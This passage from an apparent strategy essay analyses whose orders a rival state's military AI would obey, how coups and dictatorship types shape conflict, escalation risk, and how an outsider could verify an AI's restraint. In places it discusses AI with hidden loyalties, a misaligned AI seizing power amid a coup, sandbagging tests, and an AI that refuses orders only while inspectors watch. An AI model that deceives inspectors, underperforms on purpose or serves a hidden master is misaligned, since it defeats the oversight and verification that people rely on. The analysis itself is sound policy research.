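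The sceptics' arguments should lower Y's enmity if they apply more strongly to a controlled superintelligence than to an uncontrolled one. The nuclear deterrence argument seems to apply more strongly to a controlled one, because a few surviving warheads could restrain X's government but might not restrain an uncontrolled system. Production delays, however, would slow an uncontrolled AI as well. If both dangers are a tenth as serious as people claim, Y should worry less about each, but its enmity stays the same, because enmity measures only how the two compare.

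Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that learning that AI is unlikely to escape control could make somebody more likely to misuse it deliberately. Evidence that X's AI will stay under control would then give its rivals more reason to fear X's government, as in the illustration of expected harm.

### What would change people's minds

People who expect superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals should become less confident if states that fall behind keep catching up within months, through theft or their own research, or if submarines hidden with the help of AI keep evading AI-assisted searches. Sceptics should reconsider if automated research gave one developer a sudden lead that its rivals could not close, or if a military exercise showed that AI could locate most of a country's nuclear forces. Governments would probably keep the result of such an exercise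 secret, so the public debate might lag well behind what officials know.

Evidence about how X would use its dominance is harder to find. Because of the power shift problem, X's treatment of small neighbours that cannot retaliate is more informative than its restraint towards Y. However, a state that respects a harmless neighbour might still want to disarm a dangerous rival.

The easiest of these questions to study is whether alignment makes X deploy sooner. A researcher with access to procurement and operational records could check whether armed forces gave AI systems more authority after tests showed they were more reliable, or expanded their use on a fixed schedule regardless of the results. A fixed schedule would support the view that Y should welcome X's alignment work, because X would be using the systems anyway.

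Such evidence would not have changed the mind of Compton, or of a Cold Warrior who sincerely preferred death to communism, because they disagreed about how much a life under foreign rule is worth. Likewise, a government that sets its enmity at 1 because it values independence above everything else is not making a mistake about AI.

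## Who inside the rival state the AI obeys

How much Y has to fear from defeat depends partly on who would command X's AI. X's announcement that its AI is aligned to "the government" leaves that open. The AI could obey the president personally, whoever holds the presidency, the cabinet, the ruling party's leaders, the general staff, the security service, or the company that trained it. They often disagree, and someone has to decide whose instructions the AI follows when they do.

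Who the AI obeys affects when the rival state uses force. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes, and Kennedy chose a blockade. If the bombers had answered to the Joint Chiefs, Khrushchev would have faced opponents who favored air strikes, even though the country was the same.

Who the AI obeys also affects how long an agreement lasts. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. An AI that obeyed the president would have dropped the agreement the same day, while one that also needed the consent of Congress might have kept honouring it.

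Finally, a faction might take over the system. A bargain with X's cabinet is worth little to Y if the head of X's security service can seize the AI by arresting one man.

### Which dictatorships start fights

The best evidence that the decision-maker's identity matters comes from research on dictatorships. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) sorts dictatorships by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether the regime's leading figures are civilians or soldiers.

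| | Insiders can punish or remove the leader | One person dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | *Machine*: the Soviet Union after Stalin | *Boss*: Saddam Hussein's Iraq |
| Military | *Junta*: Argentina's generals, 1976–83 | *Strongman*: Idi Amin's Uganda |

Weeks classified each regime using country specialists' answers to a questionnaire by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. The specialists had reported, for example, whether high office depended on the leader's personal favour and whether military officers held cabinet posts unrelated to defence. Weeks then estimated the chance that one country would start a militarised dispute with another, using pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999. A militarised dispute could be anything from a threat of force to a war. Her estimates allowed for other influences such as military strength and geography.

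Machines were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were. Weeks argues that civilian insiders tend to be sceptical of war and can remove a leader who blunders into one. Officers can also remove a leader, but they are more inclined to see force as the answer. Nobody can reliably remove a boss or a strongman, and people who win that kind of power are often unusually willing to use violence.

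Weeks calls the differences among dictatorships substantial, but disputes are rare. In a typical year, far fewer than 1% of pairs of countries enter a new dispute, and most disputes stop well short of war. Even a regime that had disputes at twice the usual rate would be at peace with most of its neighbours in most years.

Researchers disagree about how much a leader's personal dominance affects conflict. In *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, Peceny and Butler (2004) describe earlier work that found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. Lai and Slater (2006), however, found that military regimes started more disputes than party regimes, and that it made little difference whether one person dominated.

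The finding that military regimes start more conflicts is also open to question. Officers tend to take power in countries whose borders are under threat, so those threats could cause both military rule and the disputes. When researchers control for territorial threats, the link can disappear. The regime classifications also rest on specialists' judgement, and a regime that lasts thirty years supplies thirty rows of data that are not independent cases.

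If Weeks is right, Y should care whether an institution controls X's AI, and which one. X's general staff is an institution, but an AI that answers to it would be under military control, as in a junta, and Y might prefer that it answer to a civilian committee.

In a machine regime, insiders can restrain the leader because he needs them to run the army, the police and the ministries. If an AI did that work and obeyed only him, the state could also become a boss regime, in which insiders cannot restrain him, without any change to its constitution.

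But an AI that protected a dictator from coups might also make him feel safe enough to compromise. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in 2010 that leaders are less willing to make peaceful concessions when losing office is likely to mean prison or death. Weeks's data end in 1999, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Three ways a faction could own the AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, focuses mainly on the danger of a leader who no longer needs human helpers. It describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, each of which would pose a different problem for a foreign government.

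*Loyalty to one person.* A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him openly. Y might notice, since the chain of command would have to change. If it did, it should treat promises by X's cabinet or parliament as no more reliable than the leader's own word.

Someone with access to training, such as a company's chief executive, could build a system with a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the state but secretly serves him. AI systems that help to train their successors could pass the loyalty on. This would be worse for Y, because X's president might assure Y in good faith that he controls the system and be wrong. Even if Y knew the president's intentions, it would not know who would decide. If X discovered the hidden loyalty, it might also suspect that Y had put it there. A later section covers whether anyone could detect such a loyalty from outside.

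*Exclusive access.* A few people might use the most capable systems for planning, weapons design or hacking before anyone else in X could. Y would then be likely to underestimate the group's capabilities, because it could examine only weaker models. Katzke and Futerman expect a state racing to build superintelligence to do so quickly and in secret, which would keep the group small.

The group could seize power without controlling all of X's military AI. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Y therefore learns little from hearing that most of X's systems are under proper control.

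A reply in the discussion under their summary raises another danger, one that would concern every country. People who use AI to seize power must trust it to do so, and they cannot easily use human forces to keep it in check at the same time. So a coup in X would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### Moscow, August 1991

Foreign governments have already had to ask who controlled a rival's most dangerous weapons. On 18 August 1991, Soviet officials flew to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. When he refused, they left him under guard with his telephones cut off. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over.

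Three briefcases, known as Cheget, connected Soviet leaders to the nuclear command system. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had one. The plotters of the August 1991 coup, who included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, cut off Gorbachev's briefcase, leaving him with no say over the country's nuclear weapons for about three days.

Washington saw no sign that Soviet nuclear forces were preparing to fire, and it did not raise its own alert level. The coup collapsed on 21 August. Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev soon afterwards and asked whether he had lost control of the weapons. Gorbachev gave no clear answer, which Nunn took as a yes. In September, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. By the end of the year Congress had responded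 to the uncertainty about who controlled the Soviet weapons by allowing up to $400 million of the defence budget to be spent on securing and dismantling them.

Now suppose the Soviet state had also had a powerful, obedient AI. Its effect on the coup would have depended on its principal.

| The AI obeys | What happens in August 1991 |
|---|---|
| Gorbachev in person | The plotters cannot use it unless they coerce or impersonate him, but nobody else can direct it while he is cut off. |
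| Whoever is president | The outcome depends on whether the AI believes that Gorbachev is ill and that Yanayev has lawfully replaced him. |
| The defence minister | Yazov has it from the start. |
| The prime minister, defence minister and KGB chief together | All three are plotters, so they have it too. |
| The president and parliament together | The plotters need parliament. Its chairman, Anatoly Lukyanov, was later charged with them, but the full chamber might have refused. |

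Requiring three officials to agree would have been no safer here than trusting one, because all three were in the same conspiracy. Y should ask how many holders there are and how likely they are to act together.

An AI that obeyed Yazov would also have been far more useful to the plotters than the briefcases, because it would have carried out orders that their own forces resisted. A launch order could not help them arrest Boris Yeltsin, who was leading the resistance from the Russian parliament building. They needed people for that, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the building, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin.

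### China: the party's army and its chairman

Mao Zedong said in 1938 that "the Party commands the gun", and the People's Liberation Army still answers first to the Communist Party. Its high command is the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, has overall responsibility for the commission's work. The army's AI would therefore formally obey the party, but in practice the party's orders would come through Xi.

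How much the rest of the party could restrain Xi is less clear. *Checks and Balances*, a course-text chapter that reanalyses Weeks's data, cites contemporary China as a non-democracy with several centres of power. Lim describes something closer to one-man rule over the army. Of the six people who joined Xi on the commission in 2022, only one remains, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops. When Lim wrote in August 2026, the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. He also cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the army's key posts had permanent holders. In Weeks's terms, the Chinese military seems to have moved from the "machine" type towards the "boss" type.

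Xi wants the army to use more AI, and in July 2026 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that the armed forces should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The army's published doctrine focuses much more on whether a human or a machine should decide than on which human should. On 3 December 2026 *PLA Daily* repeated its position that people must bear the ultimate responsibility for war. Lim calls the newspaper's reasoning "strikingly professional rather than political", and that reasoning would apply equally to a general who disobeyed the party.

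Since August 2023, China's civilian rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites the overthrow of state power. Those rules do not cover systems the army builds for its own use. China does not appear to have published any rule on whose orders a military AI should follow if the chairman and other party leaders disagreed, though the doctrine suggests it would follow the chairman's.

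A foreign government can easily understand this arrangement while Xi is in charge, but would find it hard to predict how it will work after him. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his colleagues had used the leadership's own guard unit to arrest his widow and three of her allies. An AI loyal to the chairman would have had to work out who the chairman was, and each side would have tried to tell it whom to obey.

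### The United States: companies, the president and Congress

The American military chain of command is clearer on paper, because orders run from the president through the defence secretary to field commanders. But private companies train the AI, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War showed that a company may want limits that the government rejects.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop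 their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Signing was voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no sign that the agreement has legal force.

An audit of that kind could catch some accidents, which would help other countries too. But it is a poor test of whom the AI obeys, because a system that a chief executive designed to be secretly loyal to him would be working as he intended.

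On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that would report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of War's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice-president and the Treasury secretary. El Cronista noted that the announcement gave no timetable or indication of the group's powers, and that nothing released so far gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Foreign governments may notice that the man coordinating American AI policy also oversees the country's spy agencies.

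On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. The task force's aims include protecting American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. So far, these measures have concentrated authority over AI around the president.

Congress may resist the president's control of AI. The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their leaders promise investigations of AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several bills would let the government stop an AI system. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend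 work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns. Neither had become law by the start of December. Both would give these powers to officials whom the president can dismiss, so even a Congress that wanted to limit him might add to his control.

The president can also influence companies without any law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal on 12 November, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it reinstated him within 11 days, after Trump lobbied the directors. Beijing might conclude that American companies are less independent of the president than they look.

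Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, argues in *War on the Rocks* that the armed forces now face two alignment problems: keeping the military loyal to the constitutional order and keeping AI in line with human aims. He compares the American constitution, which sets out who has the power to decide what, with the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, which in his view consists largely of values. He proposes that the department either give its AI systems operating instructions based on law and military policy or work with developers on a framework for training military models. Either document could specify whose orders the AI should follow, which would give a foreign reader more information than the accord does.

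### One hand or many

A single leader can make peace faster than several people who must agree, so an AI that needs the consent of several people may not be Y's best hope. Mao received Nixon in 1972, after more than two decades of hostility, without needing a legislature's approval. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person, but the Senate rejected it.

Suppose Y offers X a deal, and X's AI will carry it out until X cancels it. In this invented example, each of three office-holders in X has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the deal now and a 30 per cent chance of wanting to cancel it within four years. They decide independently, and the same voting rule applies to making the deal and to cancelling it.

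| Who decides | X makes the deal | X cancels it if made | Y gets a deal that lasts four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| All three together | 51% | 3% | 50% |
| Any two of the three | 90% | 22% | 70% |

If all three leaders must agree, Y gets the most durable deal but has the smallest chance of getting one, and overall it does slightly worse than with a single leader. Y does best under majority rule, but only if the three think independently. If they always agreed, as Yazov and his fellow plotters did in 1991, Y would do no better under majority rule than with a single leader.

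Y wants X to be able to halt an operation quickly, as well as to make peace agreements. If X's agents are inside Y's power grid during a crisis, Y needs someone in X who can withdraw them within the hour, and a committee may take longer than that to assemble. X could require every holder's consent for an attack but let any one holder call a halt. If the holders were deadlocked, the AI would stop what it was doing.

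X's generals would dislike this arrangement for the same reasons they disliked locks on warheads. A single frightened or bribed official could halt a legitimate defence, and Y would know which official to threaten or bribe. The generals might accept it for operations inside Y's civilian networks but refuse it for air defence.

Y would have allies inside X in asking for rules that require shared control of X's AI. X's legislators, ministers and generals have their own reason to oppose one person controlling the AI, since he could use it against them first. That makes shared control an easier request than a promise never to attack Y, which mainly benefits foreigners. But the leader would have to give up sole control, and the more completely the AI already obeys him, the less he needs anyone else's agreement.

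## Does controllable military AI make limited conflicts more likely?

If X's officials can halt their AI agents within the hour, Y is safer once a crisis has begun, but X also risks less by starting one. Leaders often refrain from small uses of force because they fear losing control of what follows. An AI that never exceeds its orders would remove part of that fear, and X might then send agents into Y's power grid, or drones over Y's islands, more often. Each clash would be less dangerous, but Y could be in more danger overall if there were enough of them.

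### The stability–instability paradox

Strategists have met this problem before with nuclear weapons. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the *stability–instability paradox*: the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence. If X and Y are both sure that neither will start a nuclear war, either can begin a border skirmish without much fear that it will end in one. Jervis restated the argument in the 1980s but pointed out that a small war may get out of hand, so a state that begins one still runs some risk of nuclear war, a risk that controllable AI would reduce.

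The standard case is the Kargil war of 1999. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Indian troops discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions above the town of Kargil. India drove them back in less than three months of fighting that killed more than a thousand people. But it did not invade Pakistan, and it ordered its air force not to cross the line. The usual interpretation is that Pakistan's generals dared to seize the heights because they expected nuclear weapons to keep India's response small. Others stress India's restraint. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff 2013), for example, treats the war as a case of nuclear caution.

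In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), the political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that instability at the nuclear level encouraged the Kargil war, the opposite of what the stability-instability paradox predicts. Pakistan had the weaker army, so if a small war had been very unlikely to turn nuclear, India could have used its larger forces to defeat Pakistan. In Kapur's account, Pakistan could attack because escalation was a real danger, which deterred India from a full response and brought in foreign governments anxious to stop the fighting.

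### What the statistics show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the paradox by comparing pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. He found that, as Snyder predicted, when both states had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the two took more risks in less intense disputes.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code and reported that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full reply, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight a war, and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. The finding on low-level conflict depends on allowing for how often the two states had fought before they had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan,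 for example, had already fought three wars by 1971.

A statistically insignificant result may only mean too little evidence. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, forming 36 pairs, most of which are allies or far apart. Bell and Miller did find that a nuclear-armed state was more likely to have low-level conflicts with an unarmed one, but Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, showed that this finding depended heavily on Bell and Miller's statistical choices.

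The newest test supports Snyder by looking at indirect conflicts, in which states fight through others. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight this way, and they argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked such conflicts. If this finding holds up, Y should expect X's extra clashes to come mostly through proxies or deniable agents. AI agents that enter a network with nothing to identify the state that sent them would suit that kind of conflict well.

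### How better control could raise the total risk

The following example uses invented numbers. X's leader would lose 1,000 units if a clash with Y grew into an all-out war. Over ten years, he has 15 opportunities to gain from a limited use of force. Two are worth 60 units each, and the other 13 are worth 20 each.

While X's leader can't fully control his forces, each clash has a 5 per cent chance of growing into all-out war, which gives him an expected loss of 50 units per clash. He takes only the two best opportunities to start one. Then X's engineers give him AI that stays within its orders. The chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to 10 units, so all 15 opportunities look worthwhile.

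The chance of at least one all-out war is 1 minus the chance that every clash ends without one. If each of two clashes has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an all-out war, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 per cent.

| | Clashes in ten years | Chance that each one escalates | Chance of at least one all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control | 2 | 5% | About 10% |
| Good control, and the leader is as cautious as before | 2 | 1% | About 2% |
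| Good control, at the break-even point | 10 | 1% | About 10% |
| Good control, and the leader takes every opportunity | 15 | 1% | About 14% |

Control has made each clash five times safer, so X can have roughly five times as many, or about ten, before the total danger exceeds its old level. Whether better control makes Y safer therefore depends on how many more clashes X's leader enters because of it. If the 13 lesser opportunities had been worth only 5 units each, he would have ignored them, and the total risk would have fallen to 2 per cent.

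X's leader acts rationally when he takes all 15, because by his own estimate each extra clash gains him 20 units for an expected loss of 10. But Y also bears the risk of war, and the leader's calculation leaves out Y's losses.

Control also cannot remove every cause of escalation. A clash may grow because a weapon does something nobody ordered, or because a government decides to hit back harder. Suppose accidents account for 2 percentage points of the original 5 per cent risk and decisions for the other 3. Perfectly obedient AI would lower the risk of escalation in each clash only to 3 per cent, and the total risk would pass its old level at the fourth clash.

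The length of limited conflicts matters as well as their number. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models conventional wars that may turn nuclear by accident. In his model, a state's conventional strength affects both how long a war lasts and how likely such an accident is. If controllable AI made each month of fighting safer, states X and Y might be willing to fight for more months.

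Kapur's reading of Kargil implies that the stronger state would be more likely to start the extra clashes. A weak state that provokes a strong one relies on the strong one's fear of escalation. If better control reduced that fear, the weak state would lose some of its protection and might provoke less, while the strong state would have more freedom to use force. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) supports the point about the strong state with a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly lowers the chance of conventional war. Y, with its weaker systems, would have the most to fear if X became confident that it could keep a war small.

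### What drones have done to crises

The best evidence on how uncrewed systems affect escalation comes from wargames. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Each team played American military planners in a crisis between two fictional countries, Katunia and Dakastan, a US ally. In every game Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

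All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group was one in 35. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

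Seven games is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose a milder response when the aircraft was a drone. This was true even when the pilot of the crewed plane had survived, so the officers were not reacting only to a death.

Real crises have sometimes followed the same pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

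But drones may also make crises more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot down a drone. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. Drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", he is quoted as saying in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, meaning they add steps between peace and war. This is the trade-off in the table above, and knowing the direction of the two effects is not enough to tell which is larger.

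These experiments are limited evidence about AI because pilots on the ground flew the drones. They show what happens when an attack on a machine kills nobody, but they don't test what happens when commanders trust a machine to stay within its orders. The players were also responding to their own side's loss. If X's drones killed Y's soldiers, Y would still have deaths to respond to, however few of its own soldiers X had risked. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) predicts that autonomous weapons will mean fewer deaths when a state escalates a conflict as well as when it starts one, which is more plausible for the attacker than for the side attacked.

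### Recent incidents

Drones and missiles crossed NATO's eastern borders several times in November 2026, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. On 11 November NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, and searchers found the remains of a missile that had missed. An official thought the drone might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia (Daily Baltic, *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania*, 2026). Three Russian cruise missiles fell in Poland on 20 November without killing anyone. Four days later, Polish forces had permission to destroy a Russian reconnaissance drone but let it leave because of the risk to civilians and the possible consequences (Ion, *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO*, 2026). On 27 November another drone entered Latvia, and the Latvian military did not identify where it came from (Cole, *Two NATO states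 sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

None of these incidents led to fighting between Russia and NATO, which fits Lin-Greenberg's account. But they happened often, and at least one government could not tell whose drone it was dealing with, so the owner's control of it would have helped little.

India and Pakistan's four days of fighting in May 2025 are less reassuring. According to the Indian account in Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes*, Pakistan sent some 300 to 400 drones against 36 places. By the last day, the two sides were firing missiles at each other's air bases. At the time, the Indian air force denied striking Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. But in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian *loitering munition*, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then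 crashes into it, had hit the site by accident while searching for radars, according to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026).

A better-controlled weapon would presumably have spared Kirana Hills, which is a benefit of control. But confidence in such weapons could also have led India to send more of them near nuclear sites.

### Whether small wars become great ones

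The 5 and 1 per cent in the example are invented, and nobody knows the true figures. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) explain that these figures depend on three conditions. A small war becomes a war between great powers only if the great powers join opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and efforts to calm the crisis fail. They think AI will probably make the first two more likely and the third somewhat more likely, but they are surer of the direction of these effects than of their size, which they say may be small.

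The Cold War is the main difficulty for Kempkey and colleagues, because its dozens of proxy wars never led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They answer that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Officials had hours to decide, patrons could distance themselves from their proxies' actions, and each side understood the other's nuclear red lines. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that these safeguards will work as well when machines are fighting.

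The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming one, there would still have been about a one in eight chance of seeing none. At 1 per cent, the chance would have been about two in three, so the record favours the lower figure but doesn't rule out the higher one. The record also covers only the two superpowers, so it leaves out the fighting between Chinese and American troops in Korea, which lasted almost three years.

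Kempkey and colleagues also describe indirect effects that the simple arithmetic leaves out. States can test new weapons in a small war, and the war can speed up an arms race even if it never spreads. In Ukraine, an AI system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia shares what it learns with China, Iran and North Korea. If controllable AI led X to start more small wars, Y might later face better weapons.

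### When obedience is not enough

The paradox applies only if something reliably deters all-out war. Advanced AI could weaken that deterrent, for instance by making nuclear launch sites easier to find and destroy, as *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns. X and Y would then fear that any clash might be the start of a disarming strike. They might start fewer clashes, but each would be more dangerous. Knowing that the other side's weapons obey orders would not reassure either state, because the strike it fears could be one the other government ordered.

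Obedient systems also carry out bad orders, and do so quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists fatigue and sympathy for civilians among the human limits that have slowed past wars. An AI has neither, so a clash that would once have died down on its own can continue until somebody orders it to stop. If X's agents and Y's agents exchange a hundred attacks in a minute, all within their orders, X's leader may not learn that the conflict has grown beyond what he intended until after it has happened. Halting his agents would still help, but it would come too late to prevent that escalation.

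*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a scenario in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous weapons during a limited war and uses them to widen it. It also suggests that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" an adversary's strategic military networks, even under lawful and modest orders, because they might not recognise where they were.

Leaders respond to the risk they perceive, which may be lower than the real risk. If X's leader believed that each clash had a 1 per cent chance of escalating when the true figure was 3 per cent, his 15 clashes would carry a 37 per cent chance of all-out war. A system that performs well in tests but is less reliable in use, like the one X's admirals might trust too soon, could lead him to make this error.

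Leaders may also take an AI's advice about whether to fight. In 2024, researchers had five language models play the governments of rival countries. All five escalated in some way even when they had peaceful options, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Those models are now several generations old. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. One model that was restrained in open-ended games became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

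These results matter mainly for the advice a leader receives. They do not show that a controllable AI would start a war against its government's wishes, because the researchers had put the models in charge. Lin-Greenberg notes that even human experts may take more risks in a wargame than in a real crisis, and a language model may likewise treat the scenario as fiction. But if X's leader relied on an adviser with these tendencies, X's obedient weapons would carry out a plan that was already too aggressive.

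### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would change Lin-Greenberg's design so that teams decide whether to start an operation. He gave every team a crisis that had already begun, so his design measured escalation but not how often people start operations. Researchers could tell some teams that their AI agents had obeyed every recall order in testing, tell others that one agent in 20 had not, and offer every team the same opportunities to use force. If the first group started only slightly more operations, control would probably lower the total risk. If it started many times more, that would be the first direct evidence for the pessimists' view.

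All-out wars between great powers are too rare to show a trend, but researchers could also use records of real clashes to track how often limited ones lead to deaths, strikes on a rival's homeland or nuclear alerts. They would need both the number of clashes and the share that escalated, before and after a state adopted more reliable AI systems. Y could conclude little from a falling share if the number of clashes had risen faster.

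Case studies could also show how often past clashes escalated because forces exceeded their orders and how often because leaders chose to retaliate. The more often leaders did, the less escalation better control could prevent, and the fewer extra clashes it would take to cancel that benefit. Governments hold most of the evidence, and more than a year passed after the Kirana Hills strike before an Indian official explained that it had been an accident.

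## Can a rival check whom an AI obeys and what it would refuse?

Refusals, shared control and machines that keep promises can reassure Y only if Y can check that they exist and still work. Evidence that X's AI is aligned does not help Y check this. Suppose X invites Y's scientists to watch its AI for a week, and it carries out 10,000 orders exactly as X's officers meant them. Y now has good evidence that the AI will do what X's government wants, in war as well as in peace. To feel safer, Y needs evidence that the AI lacks some dangerous ability, that X keeps it away from certain work, or that it would refuse certain orders.

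### Why restraint is harder to prove than obedience

X can prove that its AI has an ability by using it, but cannot as easily prove that the AI lacks one. A model that fails a hacking test may be unable to hack or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. They also exclude agreements that concern only intentions, because a state can verify a promise only if breaking it would leave evidence. So X and Y could not usefully agree that X's AI will be peaceful, but they could agree that it will refuse every order on a written list, and Y could then test it with those orders.

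Tests of how the AI behaves become less reliable as X gets better at aligning it with its government's intent. X's government wants Y to feel reassured. If the AI knows this and can tell when Y's inspectors are present, it serves the government best by refusing an order during the inspection and obeying it afterwards. X might not have to plan the deception, beyond mentioning to the AI that inspectors were coming.

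Some limits are easier to check because they lie outside the neural network. If X requires digital signatures from three officials before its AI can enter a foreign network, ordinary software can enforce that rule, and inspectors can read the software line by line. They can also check which cables connect a system to a command network. But X could later run the same model without the software or plug in another cable, so Y still has to know what X does after the inspectors leave.

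### Four things an inspector would have to establish

Patell and Guest say that X's adversaries would have to believe two claims: that the powerful AI systems they know about cannot or will not help to destroy them, and that there are no others. The first claim has three parts, which makes four things for an inspector to establish:

- The model that Y tested has the disposition X claims for it.
- The model that X uses is the one Y tested.
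- Nobody has retrained that model since the test.
- X has no other powerful model that it has not disclosed.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state trying to avoid detection would cheat on whichever claim inspectors check least well. Checking three of the four claims very well would therefore not make up for neglecting the fourth.

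Y would need to know that the model X uses is the one Y tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing a single number in them changes the fingerprint. Y could record the fingerprint at the test and check for it later, but only with trustworthy equipment on the machines X uses. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and information that X gives the model. An AI that refuses to attack a power station may agree if its instructions say the target is part of a military exercise. Harack and colleagues call checking AI agents and tool-using systems an underexplored challenge.

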